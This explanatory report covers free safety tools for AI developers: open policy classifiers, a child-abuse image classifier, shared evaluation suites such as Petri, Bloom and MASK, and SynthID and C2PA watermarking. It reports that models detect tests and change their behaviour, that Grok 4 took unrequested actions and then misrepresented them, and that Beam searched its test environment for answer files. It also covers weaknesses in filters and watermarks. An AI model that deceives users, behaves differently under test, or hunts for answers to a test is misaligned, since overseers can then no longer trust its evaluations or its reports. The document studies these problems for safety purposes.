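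The gpt-oss-safeguard models are a free, open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts when applying a policy. The open version comes fairly close to the internal one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that applied several policies to each message and counted a result as correct only if every label was right.

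| Model | All labels right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% |

These scores look low partly because the test is strict. If errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five labels right only 47% of the time. On two older sets of test messages, the free models scored within two points of Safety Reasoner.

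The bottom two rows give some idea of how much the release saves. A challenger could already have given its policy to an ordinary open-weights model, but the extra training adds about 14 points to the larger version's score. A challenger whose own model is as good as GPT-5 gains much less accuracy, since it could get a similar score by using that model as the filter. For such a company, the main attraction of gpt-oss-safeguard is its smaller size, which should make it cheaper to run.

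OpenAI states two main limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models, so OpenAI suggests that developers consider building one for more complex risks. The models can also be too slow and compute-intensive to run on all of a large platform's content. In addition, their written reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so a moderator can't rely on it to explain the label.

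A challenger may also need its own tests in its users' languages. OpenAI tested the models in 14 languages, but with general-knowledge questions in a chat setting. The larger model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. Accuracy at applying a policy may or may not vary in the same way.

Somebody must also write the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) observes that even experienced teams struggle to turn a general safety goal into precise rules, because the work takes knowledge of both the subject and AI. In March 2026 OpenAI therefore released a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. They cover six areas:

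- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI published these policies as open source through ROOST's model community, and the policies also work with other companies' reasoning models. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and acknowledges that they don't contain everything in its internal rules. A challenger could adapt them much faster than it could write its own, but it would still have to check them against its own product.

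These releases all help less against the gravest kinds of misuse. gpt-oss-safeguard will accept a policy on biological weapons, but OpenAI recommends considering a dedicated classifier for complex risks of that sort. Anthropic has built dedicated classifiers for weapons questions by adapting Claude Haiku, but it keeps that model's weights private.

### A classifier for images of child abuse

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images. Companies have two main ways to find such material. Hash matching, as in Microsoft's PhotoDNA, compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known images. Classifiers estimate whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse, which matters more now that people can generate new images with AI. OpenAI's classifier also separately flags images that may be AI-generated.

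Few challengers could build such a tool at any price, because possessing these images is a crime in most countries and a company can't just collect a training set. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material. OpenAI itself has relied on a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, as its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* explains.

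The main benefit is less work for human reviewers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of which showed abuse, the new one would flag about 520 and still find roughly 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%.

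Early users reported results of their own:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material.
- At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. The first depends on how many flags were right, and the third on how much of the material the classifier found.

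OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the classifier performs and where it fails. The classifier detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that Black children could be less protected if the test images are representative. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, and point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better because their developers publish no such cards. Camille François, a co-author of the article, works at ROOST, which helps distribute the classifier.

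ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports other limits given in the card. The classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The share of its flags that are correct may also be very different on a live service, where abuse images may be much rarer than in a test set.

#### Vetting and Coop

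OpenAI runs the image classifier itself and gives approved organisations free access over the internet, rather than offering it for download like gpt-oss-safeguard. To be approved, an organisation needs a way to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC. A small company may find this harder than using the classifier, because it needs somewhere for trained reviewers to work, records of their decisions and a reliable way to send reports.

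ROOST's free program Coop supplies that software. It puts flagged images in a queue for reviewers, applies automatic rules, handles appeals and sends reports to NCMEC. It already worked with hash matching and a similar Google classifier, and it supported OpenAI's classifier from the day of release. ROOST describes Coop as the only free tool that provides both review and reporting. Organisations that use Coop have to run and maintain it on their own computers.

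The organisation still pays the reviewers. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends training them, supporting their well-being and writing a plan for who handles urgent cases. Reviewers' wages may be a new company's largest cost here, and unlike the cost of the software, they grow with the number of flagged images. Reducing false alarms therefore saves money and spares people distressing work.

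ROOST warns that stricter regulation without better tools could mean that "only incumbents can comply". It points out that a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. ROOST believes that many of these providers are willing to report but lack the tools. Some may prefer not to look, since finding abuse creates work and bad publicity, and free software won't do much to change their minds. If reports from small providers rise now that the tools are free, that would support ROOST's explanation.

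The image classifier is a club good, while gpt-oss-safeguard is a public good. The classifier is free to use and OpenAI pays for the computing, but a challenger has to send its users' images to a competitor, which could later withdraw the service or start charging for it. The same is true of OpenAI's free general moderation service for developers, which checks text and images for several kinds of harm.

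### The cost of running a filter

Free weights remove the cost of developing a classifier but not the cost of running it, which can be high. OpenAI disclosed that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing in some launches. This was a peak, since OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

Most other published figures show how much is added to the cost of running the main model. On that basis, a cost that is 16% of the total adds about 19% (16 divided by the remaining 84). The table compares the published figures in this form.

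| Filter | Added computing | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, heaviest use (2025) | About 19% | Not published |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku checking Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 25% | Not published |
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 23.7% | 0.38% more refusals |
| Anthropic's newer system (2026) | About 1% | 0.05% of harmless requests refused |

The second row comes from an article by Anthropic on cheaper monitoring. The last comes from *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, which gives 1% as Anthropic's own estimate. Wrong refusals also add to compliance cost. For every million harmless requests, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 wrong refusals, and a rate of 0.05% means 500.

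*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the cost of its filter in stages. The old system checked requests and answers separately. Anthropic first replaced it with one that read each answer together with its request, which cut the rate of serious failures by more than half but cost about 50% more to run.

They then split the work between two classifiers. A small one checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so a high rate of false alarms is acceptable. This arrangement, together with more efficient software and models, cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

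Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe. While a language model writes an answer, it produces internal numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple formula that uses those numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. The finished system, which also uses a probe in its second stage, needs one fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that read whole exchanges. Adding half to 23.7% and dividing by 40 gives 0.9%, close to Anthropic's estimate of 1%.

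The cheaper system was also the hardest to defeat. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found one method that got answers to all eight test questions about weapons in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But *Exstill* points out that a two-stage design has a built-in weakness, because the stronger classifier never checks what the first stage misses.

A fall in running cost on this scale could change a challenger's decision. In the earlier example, a challenger with a benefit of $30 million refused to comply at a total cost of $39 million, including $10 million in running costs. If that $10 million was all for filtering and fell in the same proportion as Anthropic's filtering cost, to about $0.4 million, the total would be about $29.4 million and the challenger would comply.

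Probes are the cheapest part, but they are hard to share because each one works on the activations of one particular model. A probe for Claude is useless on a Mistral model. Anthropic has shared its method, but a challenger that copies it must still train and test its own probe. A challenger can do this because it has full access to its own model, while a deployer that uses someone else's model over the internet can't see the activations.

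A challenger could also build a two-stage filter from free models, with Llama Guard 4 checking everything and gpt-oss-safeguard examining what it flags. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for topics such as biology and self-harm, with small, fast classifiers choosing the content that its Safety Reasoner reviews. If checking every message with gpt-oss-safeguard added 20% to the computing bill, checking a tenth of them would add 2%, plus the cost of the first filter. The first filter may then cost more than the second, as it did in Anthropic's two-stage system without probes, where it accounted for about 77% of the cost. The challenger would also need to set Llama Guard 4 to flag more than it did in Meta's test, where it missed 31% of harmful answers in English.

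The percentage cost increases that leading companies report for filters may understate the burden on a company with a small model. A filter costs the same to run on a given message whichever model it protects, so it raises the total cost by a larger percentage when the main model is cheap to run.

### Open filters and open models

Attackers can download an open filter and study it to learn what it misses. Other layers of protection reduce this problem, because the main model's own refusals, a private classifier or a check on the user's account may still stop a request that passes the public filter. A challenger can also retrain an open filter on its own data, so that the version it uses is not public. Another option is to vet organisations and give them access without the weights, as OpenAI does with its image classifier. Closed filters sometimes fail too, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge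 that no defence is perfectly robust.

The more serious limit is that a classifier protects only the conversations that pass through it. This matters most for challengers that publish their models' weights, as Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba do with at least some of theirs. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter, and someone who plans to misuse it has no reason to install one. Even a probe, which depends on the model's own activations, is easy to leave out. These challengers can still use a classifier to protect their own websites and apps. They can also offer one to deployers that want their products to be safe, which was Meta's purpose with Llama Guard.

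OpenAI faced the same problem when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, since those models are also open. It advises against using them as chatbots but couldn't prevent it, so it tested how they behave in conversation. For the worst risks, it relied on an earlier estimate of how much harm someone could do with the original gpt-oss models, reasoning that it had trained the new versions on no additional biological or cybersecurity data. It had to make that judgment before release because it could not recall the weights afterwards.

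## Shared evaluation suites

A challenger that wants to test its own model before release can start from tests that other organisations have already written. An evaluation has five parts:

- The task set holds the questions or assignments, usually with correct answers or marking instructions.
- The running software puts each task to the model, supplies any tools it needs and records what it does.
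- The scoring method turns each response into a mark, either by checking it against an answer key or by asking a second model to grade it.
- The threshold is the score at which the developer would add safeguards or stop the release.
- Human judgement settles whether the score means what it appears to mean.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, offers free software called Inspect that handles the first three parts. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the software's guide, gives a simple example in which a model reads that Hannah moved a sweater from a bucket to a pantry and must say where she will look for it. The software prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. A second model checks whether the final answer matches the key, "pantry".

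A leader can give away the first three parts as files. It can also publish its thresholds, but a challenger with different safeguards and customers may need different ones. The challenger has to hire people to supply the judgement.

Writing the tasks can be expensive. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to develop, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The first version had 4,157 questions, so each question cost about $48. Running a finished test is much cheaper. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* estimates that one full run of eight cybersecurity tests costs between $29 and $213, depending on the model. Sharing tests therefore removes nearly all of the fixed cost of writing tasks and leaves a small running cost.

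### One model, from download to decision

Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weights model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's testing in detail. The tests included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in work with viruses.

1. Reflection took the July 2026 release of the test. It left out the 172 questions that need images and kept the other 107.
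2. It ran every question three times, with Beam's reasoning effort at the highest setting and no tools.
3. Each question lists four to ten statements. Beam earned a point only if it chose every correct statement and no incorrect one.
4. Inspect's instructions used a dollar sign to mark where the answer letters should go, and some models copied the sign into their answers. The software then treated valid answers as missing, so Reflection removed the sign before scoring.
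5. Beam scored 52%, while human experts had scored 21.1% on the same kind of text-only question. It tied for third among 13 open-weights models.
6. Reflection considered this score alongside its other evidence and rated Beam's biological-weapons risk "Limited".

The dollar sign could have made a model look safer than it was. The software counts an answer it can't read as wrong, so a model with a formatting problem looks less capable and therefore safer. Inspect Evals fixed a similar fault in April 2026. Its phishing test had been recording a zero whenever the grading model wrapped its verdict in formatting marks or added a sentence before it. A new competitor that trusts the software without reading the transcripts can get a reassuring result that is only due to a grading fault.

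#### Finding the model's full ability

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. In one task, Beam had to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could later reassemble. It succeeded in 82% of completed attempts, but solved all ten sequences at least once in three tries. In a harder task, which involved getting past the screening of DNA orders, its average score was 27.9% and its best-of-three score was 51.6%. The best score is often more relevant because someone who means harm can keep trying.

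Reflection put less effort into testing Beam on the chemistry part of WMDP. It compared the probabilities that Beam assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, so Beam couldn't reason before answering, and it scored 62.4%. That score may well understate the ability of a model designed for reasoning. To find out, a challenger has to try other prompts, tools and time limits, which takes skilled staff.

#### Expert review

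Reflection also read transcripts to learn why Beam failed, because the scores alone did not show why. On the DNA-screening task, Beam often proposed methods that the marking scheme did not cover. It also searched its test environment for files that might contain answers, but found none that helped.

Question sets can't show whether a model helps a real person, so Reflection paid for a small trial. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points, so the trial is too small to rank the two models. It still required an outside recruiter, a specialist consultancy and two influenza experts, which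 a free test doesn't provide.

#### Choosing the threshold

Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that could serve as weapons. This was the highest score of the 13 models and almost twice the 31% needed to beat the median expert. Reflection still rated the risk "Limited" because its framework counts only the danger a model adds beyond that of comparable open-weights models. An attacker could download GLM-5.2 instead, which scored 60.7%.

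The argument is reasonable for a single release. But if every developer of open-weights models reasons this way, their models can all become more dangerous without any one of them exceeding a limit. A shared test lets developers measure their models the same way, but each still decides whether its own result is acceptable.

### The main suites

Eight widely used packages fall into two groups: those that leading companies gave away, and those that governments and non-profits made.

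| Suite | Made by | What it measures | Terms | Who looks after it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Anthropic | Conduct in simulated conversations | Open source | Meridian Labs |
| Bloom | Anthropic | How often one chosen behaviour occurs | Open source | Meridian Labs offers a version that runs on Petri |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | Help with cyberattacks, insecure code, defensive skill | Open source | Meta; Inspect Evals keeps an adapted version |
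| Inspect | UK AISI | Nothing by itself; it runs other tests | MIT licence | UK AISI |
| Inspect Evals | UK AISI, Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact | More than 200 ready-made tests | Open source | Arcadia Impact |
| WMDP | Academic and industry partners | Knowledge close to weapons and hacking | Public | Center for AI Safety |
| VCT | SecureBio | Practical virology knowledge | Dated releases | SecureBio |
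| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Honesty under pressure | Public | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |

Only the first three can provide evidence of leaders' motives. The others also save challengers money, but leaders did not decide to release them. This division is not quite exact, because the industry's AI Safety Fund has supported some outside tests.

#### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic developed Petri in its fellowship programme for researchers and released it in October 2025. Petri uses three models. An auditor plays the user and simulates any tools, the target is the model under test, and a judge scores the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 starting scenarios and 38 qualities to judge, such as flattery and dangerous conduct. A full run takes a few hours.

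In May 2026, Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder created Inspect (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said that having an independent organization run Petri would help people see the results as neutral and credible. The company has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it also benefits if others trust the test.

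Petri is free, but a good audit depends on strong models. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends using the strongest available model as judge and attributes most disappointing results to weak auditors. A new competitor with a weaker model will probably pay to use a leading developer's model as both auditor and judge. That developer may block an account that generates too many harmful requests, and some of these tests generate such requests by design.

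Bloom, an evaluation tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, measures one behaviour at a time in depth. The user describes the behaviour, and Bloom identifies what to look for, generates scenarios, runs them with the model being tested and scores the transcripts. Anthropic used it to build tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, in a few days.

Claude models did best overall on those four tests, but a Claude model also wrote the scenarios and judged the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) defend the choice of judge in *Bloom*. They compared 11 models with human markers on 40 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the humans most closely (correlation 0.86). They acknowledge that they refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Claude models' mistakes. They also found that changing the model that acts out the scenarios can shift scores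 substantially.

A later comparison run with Petri reduced this problem by using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 performed about equally well. A new competitor that wants outsiders to believe its results would do well to use judges from several developers too, although three judges cost more than one.

#### CyberSecEval

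*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of Meta's evaluation suite, which tested whether coding assistants write insecure code and help with cyberattacks. The current version, CyberSecEval 4, also tests phishing, resistance to instructions hidden in documents, and the ability to repair security flaws. Meta presents it partly as a way to encourage better tools for defenders.

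*Rethinking CyberSecEval*, by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, found drawbacks in how an earlier version of the suite detected insecure code. Inspect Evals left two of the newer tests out of its adapted version. In one, a model acts as an autonomous attacker, but the software only simulated the results of its commands. In the other, the software could not confirm that a repair worked. A challenger would have learned little from either test about what its model can do to a real computer.

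#### Inspect and its test library

AISI released Inspect in May 2024 and still maintains it at public expense, with a release in September 2026 (UK AISI, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, 2026). The MIT licence lets companies use and change the code commercially. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the evaluation group Apollo Research abandoned its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

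According to the same announcement, a testing team that uses Inspect still needs somewhere safe to run code that a model writes, a way to track the team's use of other companies' models, and computers large enough to host the model. Teams have usually built all this from scratch. AISI's playbook explains how its own system works and links to open-source code for some of it.

The library of tests has been harder to fund. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact, the British non-profit that manages Inspect Evals under contract to AISI, asked for enough money for three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. It then asked donors for $50,000, which individual grant-makers provided. Users told Arcadia Impact that they had to check the tests themselves, because some crashed and others failed without warning. Few users have a reason to pay for the upkeep of a public good, because they can use it for free.

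#### Knowledge and honesty

WMDP, VCT and MASK were created outside the leading AI developers. WMDP tests for knowledge that is close to dangerous, and researchers also use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. It was later cut to 3,668 questions. VCT is harder, and even specialists get most of its questions wrong.

MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to contradict that belief, for example by asking it to invent statistics or defend an earlier falsehood. A false statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief, so sincere mistakes don't count. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A new competitor therefore can't assume that a better model will pass, and needs to run the test on each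 one.

### Leaked questions

Developers train models on text from the internet, where public test questions also appear. Anthropic gave this as one reason for building Bloom, which writes new scenarios for each run. Researchers can still compare results if they publish the settings file that produced the scenarios.

The chemistry scores on WMDP suggest that memorisation has had limited effect so far. Models that had memorised the answers should score close to 100%, but the 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, even though the questions have been public since March 2024. The biology part is less useful for telling models apart. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 83% and 86% for three open-weights models, and *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) gives 84% for Nova Premier.

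Leaks do the most harm to tests of conduct, such as honesty or refusal, because a model that has learned the expected answers looks safer than it is. Fresh scenarios are therefore most valuable for these tests. Leaks do less harm to tests of dangerous knowledge, since a model that has memorised answers about viruses seems more dangerous than it is and the developer errs towards caution.

### Models that notice the test

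Many capable models can tell that they are in a test and adjust their behaviour. To reduce this in Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to include more ordinary detail and added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, the changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested.

Making the tests more realistic also made low scores harder to interpret. Opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, and some models missed them. A low score could mean that the model had behaved well or that it had never noticed the opportunity.

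Reflection checked Beam's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Beam made such remarks about as often in safety tests as in ordinary conversations, except in tests that used tricks to get round safeguards. This is somewhat reassuring, but as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Dish, an add-on that Meridian Labs developed with AISI, runs Petri inside the software that customers use, with the product's real instructions and tools. Reflection went further and put Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, with spending limits and human approval for bank transfers. Tests like these produce better evidence, but each developer has to fit them to its own product, so sharing them saves less work.

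### Tests that stay private

The most revealing tests of dangerous abilities would be risky to publish. WMDP excludes sensitive and export-controlled information and instead tests for the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge. VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score on either benchmark is a warning, but neither shows whether a model can guide someone through an attack.

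To test Beam's hacking ability, Reflection used 50 challenges from the security company Irregular. In each, Beam had to break into isolated computer systems by itself and retrieve a hidden code, using up to 1,000 commands. Irregular does not publish the challenges or their solutions, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions. The challenges are a club good, since a new competitor needs an arrangement with Irregular to use them.

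It is probably right to keep the most dangerous material secret, but this means free suites reduce compliance costs least where the danger is greatest. A public body could partly make up for this by running private tests for small developers at no charge. It would need strong security, and UK AISI was still improving the security of its own dangerous-capability tests in October 2026.

### Good scores in place of safety work

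A free test may tempt a company to publish a good score and do little else. It can choose tests that its model does well on, and few customers will know what those tests leave out.

A developer can also improve a score without changing the knowledge in the model. A later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes SciGuard, a safety layer around GPT-4. Its instructions for WMDP were to choose an answer at random whenever a question might involve hazardous information. Accuracy on the chemistry questions fell from 69% to 43%, although GPT-4 itself was unchanged. The layer may protect people who use GPT-4 through it. The same score would be misleading for an open-weights model, because anyone could remove the layer.

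Defenders of common tests argue that the tests make results comparable and make it visible when a developer refuses to run them. But results are comparable only if developers use the same settings as well as the same questions. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions and Meta's Code World Model scored 64.6%, but these scores aren't comparable if Meta let its model reason before answering.

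Comparisons work better when one tester runs every model the same way. Reflection gave 13 models BioTIER, a SecureBio test that includes 398 high-risk biology requests a model should refuse. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten each refused at most 35.9%. Reflection had an interest in publishing a result that made Beam look good, but SecureBio wrote the test, and other researchers can repeat it on the same downloadable models.

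A company that declines to test its models can't stop others from testing them after release. Anthropic ran Petri on rivals' models and found that xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it. Developers have a reason to run Petri before others publish such a finding about their models, which adds to the benefit of complying.

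Outside testing puts less pressure on developers when the release itself is the danger. If a challenger publishes a model's weights before anyone has tested whether the model can help with biological weapons, a bad score a month later will embarrass the company, but it can't recall the weights. For such abilities, the norm still depends on the developer testing before release and being willing to delay or cancel it.

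## Shared watermarking tools

A free classifier or test suite is useful to a challenger even if no other company adopts it. A watermark (a hidden pattern in generated text, images or sound) helps only if people can check for it, and they have little reason to check unless most generators add one. Each company that adopts watermarking makes checking more worthwhile for everyone, which economists call a network effect.

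Suppose half the images in a news feed are AI-generated and watermarks are never lost. If half of the AI images carry a watermark, an image without one has a 33% chance of being AI-generated. If 90% carry one, the chance falls to 9%. One popular generator that doesn't watermark its images can keep that chance high. The problem may be worse than the generator's market share suggests, because people who want to pass off fakes will choose it.

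### How SynthID marks text

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the text version. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. SynthID leaves the model alone and changes only the draw:

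1. The developer chooses a secret key, which is a long number.
2. Before each new token, the software combines the key with the previous four tokens to make a seed. The seed looks random, but anyone with the key can recompute it.
3. The seed gives every possible token a row of scores, each 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores are as unpredictable as coin flips.
4. The software draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once.
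5. The candidates meet in pairs in a knockout tournament. The first score decides the first round, the second score decides the second round, and so on, with ties broken at random. The model writes the winner.

A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates. Suppose the sentence so far is "For dinner we cooked", and the draw produces "pasta" four times, "rice" twice, and "soup" and "fish" once each. The seed gives them these scores:

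| Word | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| rice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| soup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

- Round 1: rice beats pasta, pasta meets pasta, soup beats pasta, and rice beats fish.
- Round 2: soup beats rice, and pasta beats rice.
- Round 3: pasta beats soup.

The model writes "pasta", whose three scores average 0.67. With different preceding words or another key, "rice" might have won. Averaged over all seeds, each word's chance of winning equals the probability the model assigned it, provided each match has only two candidates. Larger matches make the watermark stronger but reduce the quality of the text.

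The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the seed at each position in a passage, looks up the scores of the tokens that are there, and averages them:

Score = (sum of all the scores) ÷ (m × T)

Here m is the number of rounds and T is the number of tokens. Text written by a person, or by a model with a different key, should average about 0.5, while watermarked text averages slightly more.

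Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, so a 200-token passage yields 6,000 scores. If those scores behave like coin flips, unmarked text averages above 0.515 only 1% of the time. The equivalent cutoff for a 50-token passage is 0.530. If marked text averaged a hypothetical 0.52, the detector would catch about 78% of 200-token passages but only 22% of 50-token ones.

The mark also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. After "The capital of France is", all the candidates will probably be "Paris", so the tournament changes nothing. Factual answers, mathematics and computer code therefore carry weaker marks than essays.

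### The 2024 study

Google tested the mark on its Gemini chatbot by sending a random share of users' requests to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between the marked and unmarked models, and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Ratings could miss a subtle loss of quality, but people who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference either.

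On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, watermarking raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The extra computation stays the same as models grow, so the percentage is smaller for larger models. The researchers also tested detection on a Mistral AI model, which suggests that a new competitor could use the method without rebuilding its system.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens the watermark, that attackers may forge or remove it, and that it can't identify text from companies that don't use it.

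### SynthID in 2026

Google has released the code of the text watermark, including a version for Hugging Face's widely used software for running open models, according to InfoQ (2026). The code is a public good, but Google does not share its key, so anyone who uses the code must create their own.

The image, video and audio marks are closer to a club good, because other companies have obtained them through partnerships with Google. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the partners. OpenAI added the mark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). By October, more than 180 billion items carried SynthID marks, according to a Google figure reported in gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos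 now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

In October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone who signs in can check an image, video or sound file for AI watermarks. It recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) expects Apple's to follow. An image from any other company's generator gets the same result as a photograph.

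The image mark appears to be hard to remove. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites Google's own test of a version for partners. After the most damaging alterations, the detector still found 99.72% of the marks, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. The next best method found 83.37%. Google gives no accuracy figures for the public website.

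Text watermarking is more fragmented. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID's text method with its own key. OpenAI built a different method, textGrain, which it announced in October 2026 and plans to release as open source. OpenAI says textGrain did at least as well as SynthID in its own comparisons.

In OpenAI's tests, reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with false alarms set at 1%. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. A text watermark can therefore help detect careless copying, but it won't stop someone who is trying to hide the source.

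### Signed metadata

The main alternative for files is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A generator attaches a note recording where the file came from and how someone made or edited it, and signs the note with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't produce new signatures, so sharing it doesn't make forgery easier.

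OpenAI has joined the coalition's steering committee. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, though adoption is uneven. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard, so it can also record that a picture came from a camera.

| | SynthID for images | C2PA metadata |
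|---|---|---|
| Where the mark is | In the pixels | In a signed note attached to the file |
| What it tells a reader | A participating company's AI probably made or edited the image | Where the file came from, how someone made or edited it, and who signed the note |
| After a screenshot | Usually survives | Disappears |
| Who can check it | People with access to a detector | Anyone with compatible software |
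| Who controls the technology | Google | An industry coalition |

OpenAI puts both Google's watermark and C2PA metadata on its images because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A new competitor can adopt C2PA without a partnership with Google, but anyone can strip the metadata by taking a screenshot.

### What a challenger still pays

Free code removes most of the fixed cost of designing a text watermark, and the running cost is tiny. A new competitor still has to keep its key secret for as long as it wants old text to remain detectable. It must also run a detector, decide who may use it, and respond to people who say it wrongly flagged their writing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a school that checks 1,000 essays by students who never used AI would flag about ten.

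Deployers avoid nearly all of this work. OpenAI says that business customers can pass its marks along with no additional investment.

A challenger could lose more money from customers' dislike of marked AI content than it spends on watermarking software. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) relays a researcher's point that people engage significantly less with media once they know AI made it. Anthropic also faced complaints that marking would make Claude's writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words.

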